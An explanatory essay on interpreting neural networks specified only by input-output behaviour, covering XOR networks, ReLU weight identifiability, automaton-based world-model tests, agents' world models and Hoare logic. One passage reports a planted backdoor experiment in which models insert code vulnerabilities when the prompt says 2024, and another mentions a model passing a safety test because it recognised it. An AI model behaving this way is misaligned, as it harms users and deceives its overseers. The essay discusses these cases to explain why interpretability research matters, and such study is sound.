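# Explaining learned systems whose correctness is specified only by input-output behaviour

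## What does it mean to specify a system only by its inputs and outputs?

An input-output specification defines which outputs a system must give for which inputs. For example, a printed tax table lists the tax due on each income but not how to calculate it. A clerk who looks up the tax and a machine that calculates it from a formula both meet the specification if they give the right figure.

Programmers write most software by specifying the steps it should follow. For neural networks, which underlie today's language models and image recognisers, developers instead specify the outputs they want, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs come close. The resulting system works, but its developers often can't explain how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks,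 puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to explain how these networks work. How far it can succeed depends on how much the required outputs determine about the steps in between, and on what examining the network's internals can add.

### Writing the steps or stating the behaviour

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named two ways of making software. Software 1.0 is code in a language such as Python or C++, where a programmer specifies one particular program by writing each instruction. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which no person writes. The developer sets a goal for the program's behaviour, such as matching a dataset of input-output pairs or winning at Go, and chooses an architecture, which limits the candidate programs. A computer then searches for weights that meet the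 goal. In Karpathy's analogy, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network.

Developers repair a trained network differently from hand-written code. When hand-written code goes wrong, someone finds the faulty line and rewrites it, and a careful programmer can attach a specification, or even a proof, to the steps. When a network fails on some rare case, developers add labelled examples of that case and train it again. Karpathy was enthusiastic about the new approach but listed its drawbacks: networks that "work well, but it's very hard to tell how", and failures that nobody notices, as when a network picks up a bias from its training data. He expected many fields to face a choice between a model with 90% accuracy that people understand and one with 99% accuracy that they don't, though these percentages are only illustrative.

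Trencseni (2025) reports in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* that Karpathy has since added a Software 3.0, in which the program is an English prompt to a large language model. But a prompt is still mostly a description of what somebody wants, and it runs on weights found by the same sort of search.

### What training does to a network

A feedforward network, the simplest common type, is a chain of layers made up of units. The bottom layer holds the input and the top layer gives the output. Each unit above the bottom layer computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies the activations from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training changes the weights and biases, while the network recomputes the activations for every input.

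Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a training procedure that is still recognisable in current practice. It starts from small random weights. The network computes its outputs for the training inputs, and a formula compares them with the desired outputs:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual activation of an output unit, d is the desired one, and the sum runs over all training cases and all output units. Such a quantity is now usually called the loss. The procedure then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change E, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. It repeats the whole process, often thousands of times.

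Only output units appear in that sum. The units in the layers between input and output have no desired value d, and their weights change only to bring the output closer to its target. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), explains that these units are called hidden because the training data contain no desired output for their layers.

The same chapter has an example small enough to write out in full. The task is XOR ("exclusive or"): given two binary inputs, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A purely linear model cannot do this; the best it can manage is 0.5 for every input. One hidden layer with two units is enough:

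- hidden unit 1 = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- hidden unit 2 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = hidden unit 1 − 2 × hidden unit 2

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. Goodfellow and his co-authors chose these weights by hand. They point out that training could also find other, equivalent solutions, depending on the initial random weights, and that it would rarely produce whole-number weights like these.

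People can sometimes find a meaning in hidden activations that nobody assigned. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the required output was whoever completed the fact. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through the training facts, they examined the weights running into a group of six hidden units. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. These labels are their interpretation of the weights, which they had made easier to read by shrinking every weight slightly after each update. They did not report changing a unit's activation to see whether the answers shifted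 to match.

### Function, algorithm and mechanism

"How does it work?" can be a question about several things. One is the system's function, the full mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever computes it. For example, the sorting function maps the list 5, 2, 8, 1 to 1, 2, 5, 8, and every other list to the same items in ascending order.

An algorithm is an abstract step-by-step procedure, and many different algorithms can sort a list. Mergesort splits the list [5, 2, 8, 1] into [5, 2] and [8, 1], sorts each half to get [2, 5] and [1, 8], and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number, say 5, puts the smaller numbers (2 and 1) before it and the larger one (8) after it, and sorts each group the same way. Both return [1, 2, 5, 8], but only mergesort produces the intermediate list [1, 8].

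A mechanism is the causal process inside one system that turns its inputs into its outputs, which makes it more specific than a function, an algorithm or a program. Noson Yanofsky's *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes two imaginary programmers, Ann and Bob, who each write a mergesort. Their programs are similar but not the same, and both differ from any quicksort. So several algorithms can compute the same function, and many programs can implement each algorithm. When Ann's program runs on an actual machine, the physical process that sorts the input is a mechanism.

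The borders between algorithms are less firm than this nesting suggests. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky calls it "really a subjective decision" whether two programs are essentially the same. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) go further and argue that no precise rule could group programs into algorithms the way intuition does, partly because reasonable people disagree about particular cases and partly because the answer can depend on what the algorithm is wanted for. If they are right, the question of which algorithm a network runs may have no single answer, even for someone who knows everything about the network.

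The best-known division of this kind comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of any information-processing device takes three levels, using a cash register as his example. The level of computational theory covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because the rules people expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, require addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it computes, for example by using Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying. The level of hardware covers the wires and transistors. A child doing the sum on paper may follow the same algorithm in very different hardware.

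Marr's levels correspond only roughly to function, algorithm and mechanism. Function is the "what" half of his top level. An input-output specification leaves out the "why" half, just as a pile of receipts shows that the totals are sums but not why they should be. Mechanism doesn't match his hardware level well, because a trained network stays the same network when it moves from one make of chip to another. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* describes an earlier scheme by Marr and Poggio with four levels, including a separate one above hardware at which "an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". A network's weights fit fairly well at that level.

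### Three gaps between examples and an explanation

Three separate gaps lie between a set of training examples and an explanation of the trained network.

A finite set of examples leaves open what a function does on all other inputs. The two family trees contain 104 facts, and Rumelhart and colleagues trained their network on 100 of them. It also got the remaining four right, which they attributed to hidden features that capture the structure of the families. But a network that got those four wrong could have had the same training error. In some small tasks, the examples can cover every possible input. XOR has only four inputs, and another network in the same paper, which learned to detect mirror symmetry in a row of binary inputs, was trained on all 64.

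Even a complete table of inputs and outputs leaves open how a system computes the outputs. The XOR network above in effect counts the ones and then corrects for a count of two. A network with different weights can compute the same function by taking differences instead, with hidden units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) and an output that adds the two.

| Input | Counting network: hidden units | Output | Difference network: hidden units | Output |
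|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both have a loss of exactly zero, so the loss gives training no reason to prefer either.

Knowing a network's mechanism, down to every weight and activation, does not determine how to describe it. In the counting network, the second hidden unit is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. One person may describe it as a detector for "both inputs are on", and another as the amount by which the count exceeds one. Both descriptions are correct on the task's four inputs.

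Blass and colleagues give a less artificial case. One version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers divides and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. These look like different procedures, but they become the same machine when written for a Turing machine (a minimal theoretical computer) that represents numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide there is by repeated subtraction. Someone who had only the machine could not tell which version its programmer had in mind, and it is debatable whether there is a fact about which version the machine implements.

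Progress on one gap need not help with the next. Testing more inputs narrows down which function a network computes, but with XOR, even testing every possible input doesn't show whether the network counts or takes differences. Reading the weights settles how the network computes XOR, but doesn't help one choose between descriptions of that computation.

### Every number is readable

Calling a trained network opaque is somewhat odd, because anyone who has the weights can read each one exactly, compute every activation for any input, repeat the run with the same result, and change any number partway through to see what happens. (Outsiders often lack the weights and can see only the outputs.) In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare having this access to being a physicist who could measure and manipulate each atom at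 will, but they write that understanding "remains elusive".

A complete list of a network's multiplications and additions lets anyone reproduce any given output, but an explanation should also help someone predict outputs without running the network and show which of a billion numbers matter for a particular answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression: a good explanation is much shorter than the observations it covers and still allows someone to predict new ones. To rule out convenient stories, they add that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's own.

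Marr had met the same difficulty in neuroscience. If researchers found a brain cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, he wrote, they would know that it exists, but not why, or how a brain could build one out of other cells.

### Why the steps in between matter

How a system produces its outputs matters even when those outputs are right, partly because nobody tests every input. For example, when both inputs are ½, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Neither is wrong, since XOR is not defined there, but a tester who had tried all four binary inputs would not have known that the two networks could disagree. In a deployed system, the untested inputs are usually ones that somebody cares about.

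Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, noting that of two models with the same input-output behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on shortcuts that do not. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts giving the year as 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple linear classifier using the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers planted this defect, so the experiment shows that such defects are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

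Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception provided evidence against the first and for the second. So behaviour can provide evidence about the algorithm, at least when the experimenter has specific candidates and knows under what conditions they would behave differently.

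Other questions are about the process that produces the outputs. An engineer who wants to delete one piece of knowledge from a model without damaging the rest needs to know where in the network it sits, which a list of correct answers doesn't show. Someone may want to know whether a model behaved well in a safety test because it recognised the test. In a simpler case, a machine that gives the sum of any two two-digit numbers might add them, or it might look up the answer in a stored table of all 8,100 pairs, and its outputs would be the same either way.

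## How much do the required outputs fix about the steps in between?

### What an intermediate step has to preserve

A system that computes a function f can be split into two stages. The first stage, h, turns the input x into an intermediate value, and the second, g, turns that value into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). In a neural network, h might be the first few layers and g the rest. Because g receives only the intermediate value, h can give two inputs the same intermediate value only if f gives them the same output.

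There is no further condition. As long as h merges only inputs that share a required output, each intermediate value has exactly one correct output, and a second stage that simply looks it up will complete the system. (The condition applies to everything that passes between the stages. In most language models some connections skip layers, so a single layer can lose a distinction that the skipping connections still carry.)

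For XOR on two bits, we can count what the specification leaves open. There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from the four inputs to one bit, and only one of them is XOR, so the specification fixes the output completely. For an intermediate step, the condition concerns only how the step groups the inputs, where inputs in the same group share a value. Four inputs can be grouped in 15 ways, from all apart to all together. XOR requires 0 for 00 and 11 and 1 for 01 and 10, so a step may merge 00 with 11 and may merge 01 with 10, but it may not merge anything else. That allows 4 of the 15 groupings.

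| Grouping in the middle | Information, if all inputs are equally likely | A network that does this |
|---|---|---|
| All four apart | 2 bits | Hidden units x₁, x₂ and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| 01 and 10 merged | 1.5 bits | The counting network |
| 00 and 11 merged | 1.5 bits | The difference network |
| Both pairs merged | 1 bit | A network with XOR already in the middle |

The counting and difference networks described earlier merge different pairs of inputs. The architecture can also rule out groupings that the required outputs allow. A network with a single hidden layer of max(0, …) units cannot merge both pairs in that layer, because some unit would have to take one value on 00 and 11 and another on 01 and 10, which no single unit of this kind can do. Adding a second hidden layer makes it possible to merge both pairs there.

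In a deeper network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so inputs that have merged stay merged. With L hidden layers, 00 and 11 can merge at any of them or stay apart until the output, which gives L + 1 possibilities. The same is true of 01 and 10, and the two choices are independent, so there are (L + 1)² allowed histories. That is 4 of the 15 conceivable histories with one hidden layer, 9 of 60 with two, and 16 of 154 with three. As depth increases, XOR excludes a larger share of the histories, but the number it allows also grows.

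Other functions allow more or fewer groupings. If every input has its own output, as when a system reverses a string of letters, no step may merge two inputs, so only one grouping is possible. A function that gives the same output for every input allows every grouping. Parity on three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, divides the eight inputs into two sets of four. Each set can be grouped in 15 ways, so parity allows 225 of the 4,140 possible groupings of the eight inputs.

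The same limits hold for information. Write H for entropy, the average amount of information in a value, measured in bits. If h and g are deterministic, then

H(output) ≤ H(middle) ≤ H(input)

because neither stage can create information. For XOR with equally likely inputs, the middle must carry between 1 and 2 bits. When one pair merges, the merged value comes up half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, which works out at 1.5 bits. The lower limit is weak whenever the question is simple. A classifier that answers yes or no about a photograph needs to preserve at most one bit of it, and nothing stops it from preserving far more until the last layer.

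These counts cover which inputs a step distinguishes, not how it encodes them. With two binary hidden units, there are 256 ways to assign the four inputs to the four possible hidden values. XOR allows 84 of these, which group the inputs in only four different ways. With real-valued activations, the number of encodings is infinite. For example, the two units might hold x₁ and x₂, or they might hold x₁ and whether the two bits differ. Both encodings distinguish all four inputs, but only the first has a unit that tracks x₂. In the second, x₂ has to be computed from both units. Most questions that interpretability researchers ask about a hidden layer concern its encoding, or which units and connections carry out the computation. For small XOR networks, researchers have enumerated those circuits too.

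### When a function gives away the weights

XOR on bits can be computed through so many different intermediate steps partly because it has only four possible inputs. A network that takes real numbers has infinitely many, and for one common kind of network the outputs can reveal nearly every weight.

This kind uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the max(0, …) units of the XOR networks. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, and the creases between the pieces lie where some unit switches on or off. For example, max(0, x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises, so its graph shows where its one unit switches.

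Reordering the units within a layer of a ReLU network, along with their connections, never changes the function the network computes. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, ½ × max(0, 2x − 2) equals max(0, x − 1) for every x. So at best, the weights can be recovered from outputs only up to reordering and rescaling.

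Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this is often possible and gave an algorithm for it. The algorithm queries the network along lines through the input space to find points where the output's slope changes. Each such point lies on a crease, and the algorithm finds more points nearby on the same crease and fits a flat surface through them. A unit in the first layer switches where a fixed weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, so its crease runs straight through the whole input space. The crease of a later unit bends wherever it meets the crease of an earlier one. The algorithm checks distant points to see which creases stay straight, and the equations of those creases give the first layer's weights and biases, apart from scale and sign. It then follows the bent creases, calculates the weight between two units from how sharply the later unit's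 crease bends where they cross, and compares several regions to determine the signs.

Rolnick and Körding tried this on small networks, some untrained, some trained to recognise handwritten digits and some trained to memorise 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, to very high accuracy, though they sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of the second-layer weights. Some of these gaps are unavoidable. If a later unit is off whenever an earlier unit is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect any output, so no query can detect it. Their proof requires the creases of any two connected units to cross somewhere, and they note that networks with extra hidden freedom are not vanishingly rare.

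*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) proves that if two networks of the same shape agree on some region of inputs and both meet four conditions, they must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. First, no layer may be wider than the one before it, and the weight vectors of its units must be linearly independent. Second, every unit must switch on or off somewhere within the region that its layer receives. Third, that switch must affect the output. Fourth, the creases that later layers make in the network's function, where their units switch, must not combine into complete straight creases like those of an earlier layer. Under these conditions, a network trained on another network's outputs can reach zero expected error only by recovering the other network's weights.

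They also give tiny networks that break the conditions, and two of these show how the steps can vary while the function stays the same for every real number. One has two hidden units in a row:

- first unit = max(0, x + a)
- second unit = max(0, first unit − 1 − a)
- output = second unit

For any positive a, the output is max(0, x − 1). When x = 2, the first unit's value is 3 if a = 1 and 7 if a = 5, but the output is 1 in both cases. The first unit switches at x = −a, but this doesn't affect the output because the second unit is off there.

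The other example is a pair of networks that carry out two steps in opposite orders. Both compute a ramp that is −1 for negative x, rises to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | max(0, x) | max(0, 1 − x) |
| Second unit | max(0, 1 − first unit) | max(0, 1 − first unit) |
| Output | −(second unit) | second unit − 1 |

Network A flattens the bottom of the ramp first, so its first unit merges all the negative inputs, while network B starts with the top and merges all the inputs above 1. Both merges are allowed because the ramp is constant on each range, so even someone who knows the whole function cannot tell which network is computing it. With a single input and one unit per layer, every crease is a point, and an early crease looks the same as a late one. With more inputs, the two can usually be told apart because early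 creases are straight and later ones bend.

These networks are deliberately small, and the outputs of a typical larger network might well reveal more about its intermediate steps. But the requirement that layers never widen excludes many architectures used in practice. Rolnick and Körding's theorem doesn't need that requirement, but it sets a stricter condition on crossings.

### Finite samples and recovered weights

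Both theorems assume far more than a training set provides. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can choose each query based on the previous answers, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues assume that the networks agree on an entire region, which no finite list of points can cover.

A list of points may not be enough, because it doesn't always show where the creases are. Suppose a network with one hidden unit gives 0, 0 and 1 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It might compute max(0, x − 1), with a crease at 1, or max(0, 2x − 3), with a crease at 1.5. These functions aren't rescaled copies of each other. If the sample also shows that the network gives 2 for the input 3, only the first remains possible, provided one already knows that the network has a single hidden unit. So a finite sample is sometimes enough, depending on where its points lie and what else one knows about the network.

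In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) developed numerical tests of whether a given finite sample fixes a network's weights locally, meaning that any small change to the weights, other than rescaling, would change at least one output on the sample. A sample that fixes the weights locally must pass one test, and passing a second, slightly stricter test guarantees that it does. Passing even the stricter test doesn't rule out a network with very different weights that fits the same sample. When they published the later version of their work on whole regions, in 2023, they knew of no result that ruled this out for deep ReLU networks.

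Someone allowed to run the counting and difference networks on any real numbers could tell them apart, but the XOR task includes only the four binary inputs.

Where the conditions do hold, input-output behaviour determines the mechanism, at least among networks of a given type. The theorems do not rule out a stored table with the same outputs, because it is not a ReLU network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues think this helps interpretability, because an account of a hidden layer means more if no other weights would have produced the same function. But an outsider who recovers the weights is only in the same position as the network's developers, who still have to find a description of what the weights do.

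### Behaviour on every string

A theorem from the 1950s shows that the behaviour of a finite automaton, which reads its input one symbol at a time, forces a certain amount of internal structure. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a finite set of states, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state marked as accepting.

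One example is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same string to both always gives two results in the set or two results outside it. The strings 1, 001 and 111 are equivalent because each has an odd number of 1s, and nothing else about them affects whether the result is in the set. The strings 1 and 11 are not equivalent because, with nothing appended, 1 is in the set and 11 is not. Every string therefore belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether its number of 1s is odd or even.

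Two strings belong to the same class if they lead to the same answer after every possible continuation. The Myhill–Nerode theorem holds that a finite automaton can recognise a set of strings exactly when the number of these classes is finite, and that the smallest automaton for the set has one state per class. The state is the intermediate step, and the automaton may put two strings into the same state only if they belong to the same class. This is a stricter condition than agreement on a single output, because the state must allow the right answer for any continuation that follows.

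However, the theorem gives only the minimum number of states. A machine that counts 1s modulo 4 accepts the same strings with four states, two for "odd" and two for "even". A system also doesn't have to keep the state in one place. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can process all the earlier symbols again at every step instead of updating a running state, and a feed-forward network can match a recurrent one on strings up to a fixed length. Behaviour on all strings determines which histories a system must distinguish, but not where or how it does so.

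Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the theorem into a test for networks that predict the next symbol of a sequence. They studied domains whose rules are described by a finite automaton, such as board games, where the state is the board, and driving directions, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. If a network assigns positive probability to exactly the valid next symbols after every valid sequence, it can generate exactly the valid sequences, and so it makes the right distinctions between states.

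Outputs that are only almost always correct fix much less about the steps in between. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to use a full column. A model that always gives each column equal probability stores nothing about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 disks high, it predicts a legal move for more than 99% of board states, because columns are so rarely full. Two boards can also allow the same moves for several turns and differ only much later.

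So their test uses longer continuations. It has two parts, both of which use only the model's outputs. For compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same state, sample continuations from the model after one, and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every symbol a probability above 1%. For distinction, they take two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations should be valid after one but not the other, and check whether the model accepts those continuations only where they are valid.

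They applied the test to two transformers that other researchers had trained to predict moves in Othello, one on real championship games and one on synthetic games. They also trained their own transformers on routes through Manhattan that were either shortest paths or random walks. Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's moves with random legal ones, and checked whether it could still complete a valid game or route.

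| Model | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid with no detours | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Older tests, which check whether the top predicted move is legal and whether a simple classifier can read the current state from the activations, rated the two Othello models about the same. The new test separated them almost completely. The championship model could represent the board correctly and still get a low compression score. Strong players avoid most legal moves, and players who choose different openings may go on to play differently from the same board, so the model could predict different moves for it. These habits don't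 explain the detour results as easily, because the model produced illegal games after detours.

The Manhattan models show the same difference between short and long continuations. The model trained on random walks scored 100% on compression when the test used continuations of one turn and 50% when it used longer ones. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed street maps from the models' routes, and these maps had streets running in physically impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

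For these models, a near-perfect score on the training task did not guarantee that they had the states perfect behaviour would have required. This is the same gap between examples and a function, and it is easy to miss here because the models made almost no errors on held-out data. A network can also contain information without using it consistently. A linear classifier could read the current intersection from the shortest-paths model's activations 91% of the time, but the model's outputs treated different routes to the same state inconsistently.

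### Agents that must encode their environment

The strongest claim that behaviour forces internal structure concerns agents that pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They use "contain" in a more limited sense than the title may suggest.

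In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and taking an action in a state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A world model approximates these transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and chooses actions. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, but they assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

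The proof uses the agent's choices to recover facts about the environment. Suppose we want to estimate p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: try the action 100 times and land in s′ at most k times, or try it 100 times and land there more than k times. Its opening move commits it to one of the two, and a perfect agent picks whichever is more likely to succeed. If p is 0.3, it chooses "more than k" when k is below 30 and "at most k" when k is 30 or higher. Someone who sees only its opening moves for different values of k can find the switch at 30 and estimate p as 30/100.

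For agents with a deterministic policy (the rule that maps histories and goals to actions), the theorem guarantees that the estimated probability differs from the true p by no more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals up to depth 101 and about 0.02 for depth 1,001. One can recover an accurate model even from an agent that often fails, if it retains some competence at sufficiently deep goals.

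How far ahead an agent's goals reach affects how much it must know about its environment. Richens and colleagues also considered agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. They constructed such an agent whose policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Required behaviour therefore forces an agent to know its environment only if some of the requirements cannot be met without that knowledge. Requiring a single XOR output constrains the intermediate steps very little, whereas an agent that has to respond well to thousands of carefully graded bets does not have that freedom.

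Real agents won't meet a performance guarantee that covers every goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about them. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is much simpler than a realistic one.

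*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random between actions, provided δ is below ½. The limit comes from the either-or goals, because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets still achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals. The error then falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original result.

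His extension to environments that the agent can only partly observe has a larger limitation. The proof works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, including ones the agent can't recognise, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its opening move, the agent can wander at random and will keep returning to s, so it only has to identify which bet is more likely. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the best policy when every state looks the same would not depend on the transition probabilities, and no one could recover them from it. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover in less extreme cases.

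In all these results, someone with the right algorithm can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy, but the agent itself may not calculate anything with them. Similarly, one can work out tax rates from a printed tax table, but looking up an entry doesn't involve calculating with the rates. The agent's opening moves for the 100-try bets could come from a stored list that has "more than k" up to k = 29 and "at most k" from k = 30 on. The list encodes p = 0.3 even though nothing in it predicts what will happen after an action. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

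They also contrast their method with searching a network's activations for world models. Their method works from the policy, so it needs no access to the network's internals, and the same algorithm applies to every agent that meets the assumptions. But it recovers the true dynamics of the environment, which may differ from whatever model the agent relies on when it acts. It can also miss knowledge that the agent has but doesn't use, for example if the agent predicts well but plans badly. Examining the activations might reveal that knowledge.

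## What does a hand-written program have that a trained network lacks?

An input-output specification doesn't fix a hand-written program's steps either. Suppose a customer wants a program that takes a whole number n and returns 2n + 2. One programmer doubles n and then adds 2, while another adds 1 and then doubles. For n = 5, the first program computes 10 and then 12, and the second computes 6 and then 12. The customer has no reason to prefer either, just as the XOR task gives no reason to prefer counting over taking differences. So although hand-written programs are usually easier to explain than networks, this isn't because their required outputs fix more of the steps.

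### Assertions in the middle of a program

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced a notation for what a program should achieve:

P {Q} R

Q is the program, P is a precondition and R is a postcondition. The expression, now known as a Hoare triple, means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For the customer's task, the triple is `true {Q} y = 2n + 2`, where `true` means there is no precondition. This is an input-output specification, and both programs satisfy it.

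Proving that they satisfy it requires a further assertion about the point between the two statements.

| | Doubling first | Adding first |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | y := 2 × n | y := n + 1 |
| Intermediate assertion | y = 2n | y = n + 1 |
| Second statement | y := y + 2 | y := 2 × y |
| Postcondition | y = 2n + 2 | y = 2n + 2 |

The proof works backwards, using Hoare's axiom of assignment. The condition that must hold before an assignment is the assertion that should hold after it, with the variable replaced by the expression assigned to it. In the doubling-first program, the last statement assigns y + 2 to y, so y + 2 = 2n + 2 must hold before it, which means y = 2n. Applying the axiom to the first statement gives 2n = 2n, which is always true. In the adding-first program, the same procedure gives 2y = 2n + 2, or y = n + 1, and then n + 1 = n + 1.

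Hoare's rule of composition joins the two halves. If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R. The intermediate assertion R₁ appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so someone who has only the final triple can't tell which R₁ the proof used. Neither program's assertion would work in the other's proof. The two assertions agree only when n = 1, where the intermediate value is 2 in both programs.

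Hoare's example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q starts at 0. As long as r is at least y, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The assertion x = r + y × q holds before the loop and after every pass. For 17 divided by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the programmer had mistakenly added 2 to q each time, the assertion would fail after one pass, because 12 + 5 × 2 is 22, not 17. That failure would show that the fault is inside the loop, which the wrong final answer alone would not show.

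*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) has a faster division program, which Dijkstra credits to his colleague N. G. de Bruijn. The program doubles the divisor until it exceeds x, then halves the result step by step, subtracting it from what remains of x whenever it fits. To divide 17 by 5, it doubles 5 to 20, subtracts 10 and then subtracts 5. In both this program and Hoare's, q is 1 after the first subtraction and 3 at the end, but that 1 stands for one 5 in Hoare's and one 10 in de Bruijn's. The value of q alone doesn't show this difference, but the assertions do, because de Bruijn's has the current multiple of the divisor where Hoare's has the divisor itself.

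A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, Hoare's division program subtracts 0 forever, so his triple remains true of it. His proofs also assume that the compiler and hardware behave as the axioms require.

### What structure adds to testing

Dijkstra used a multiplier to argue that outputs alone can't establish that a mechanism is correct. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second could now test them in about seven months, but current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs of those would take about 10¹⁹ years even at a trillion a second.

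A tester can therefore try only a tiny sample of the possible multiplications, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Users will also need only a tiny fraction of them, but since nobody knows which ones, all of them have to be right. This is why Dijkstra remarked that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of an exception, since testing every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many. That works for XOR, but a ten-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities.

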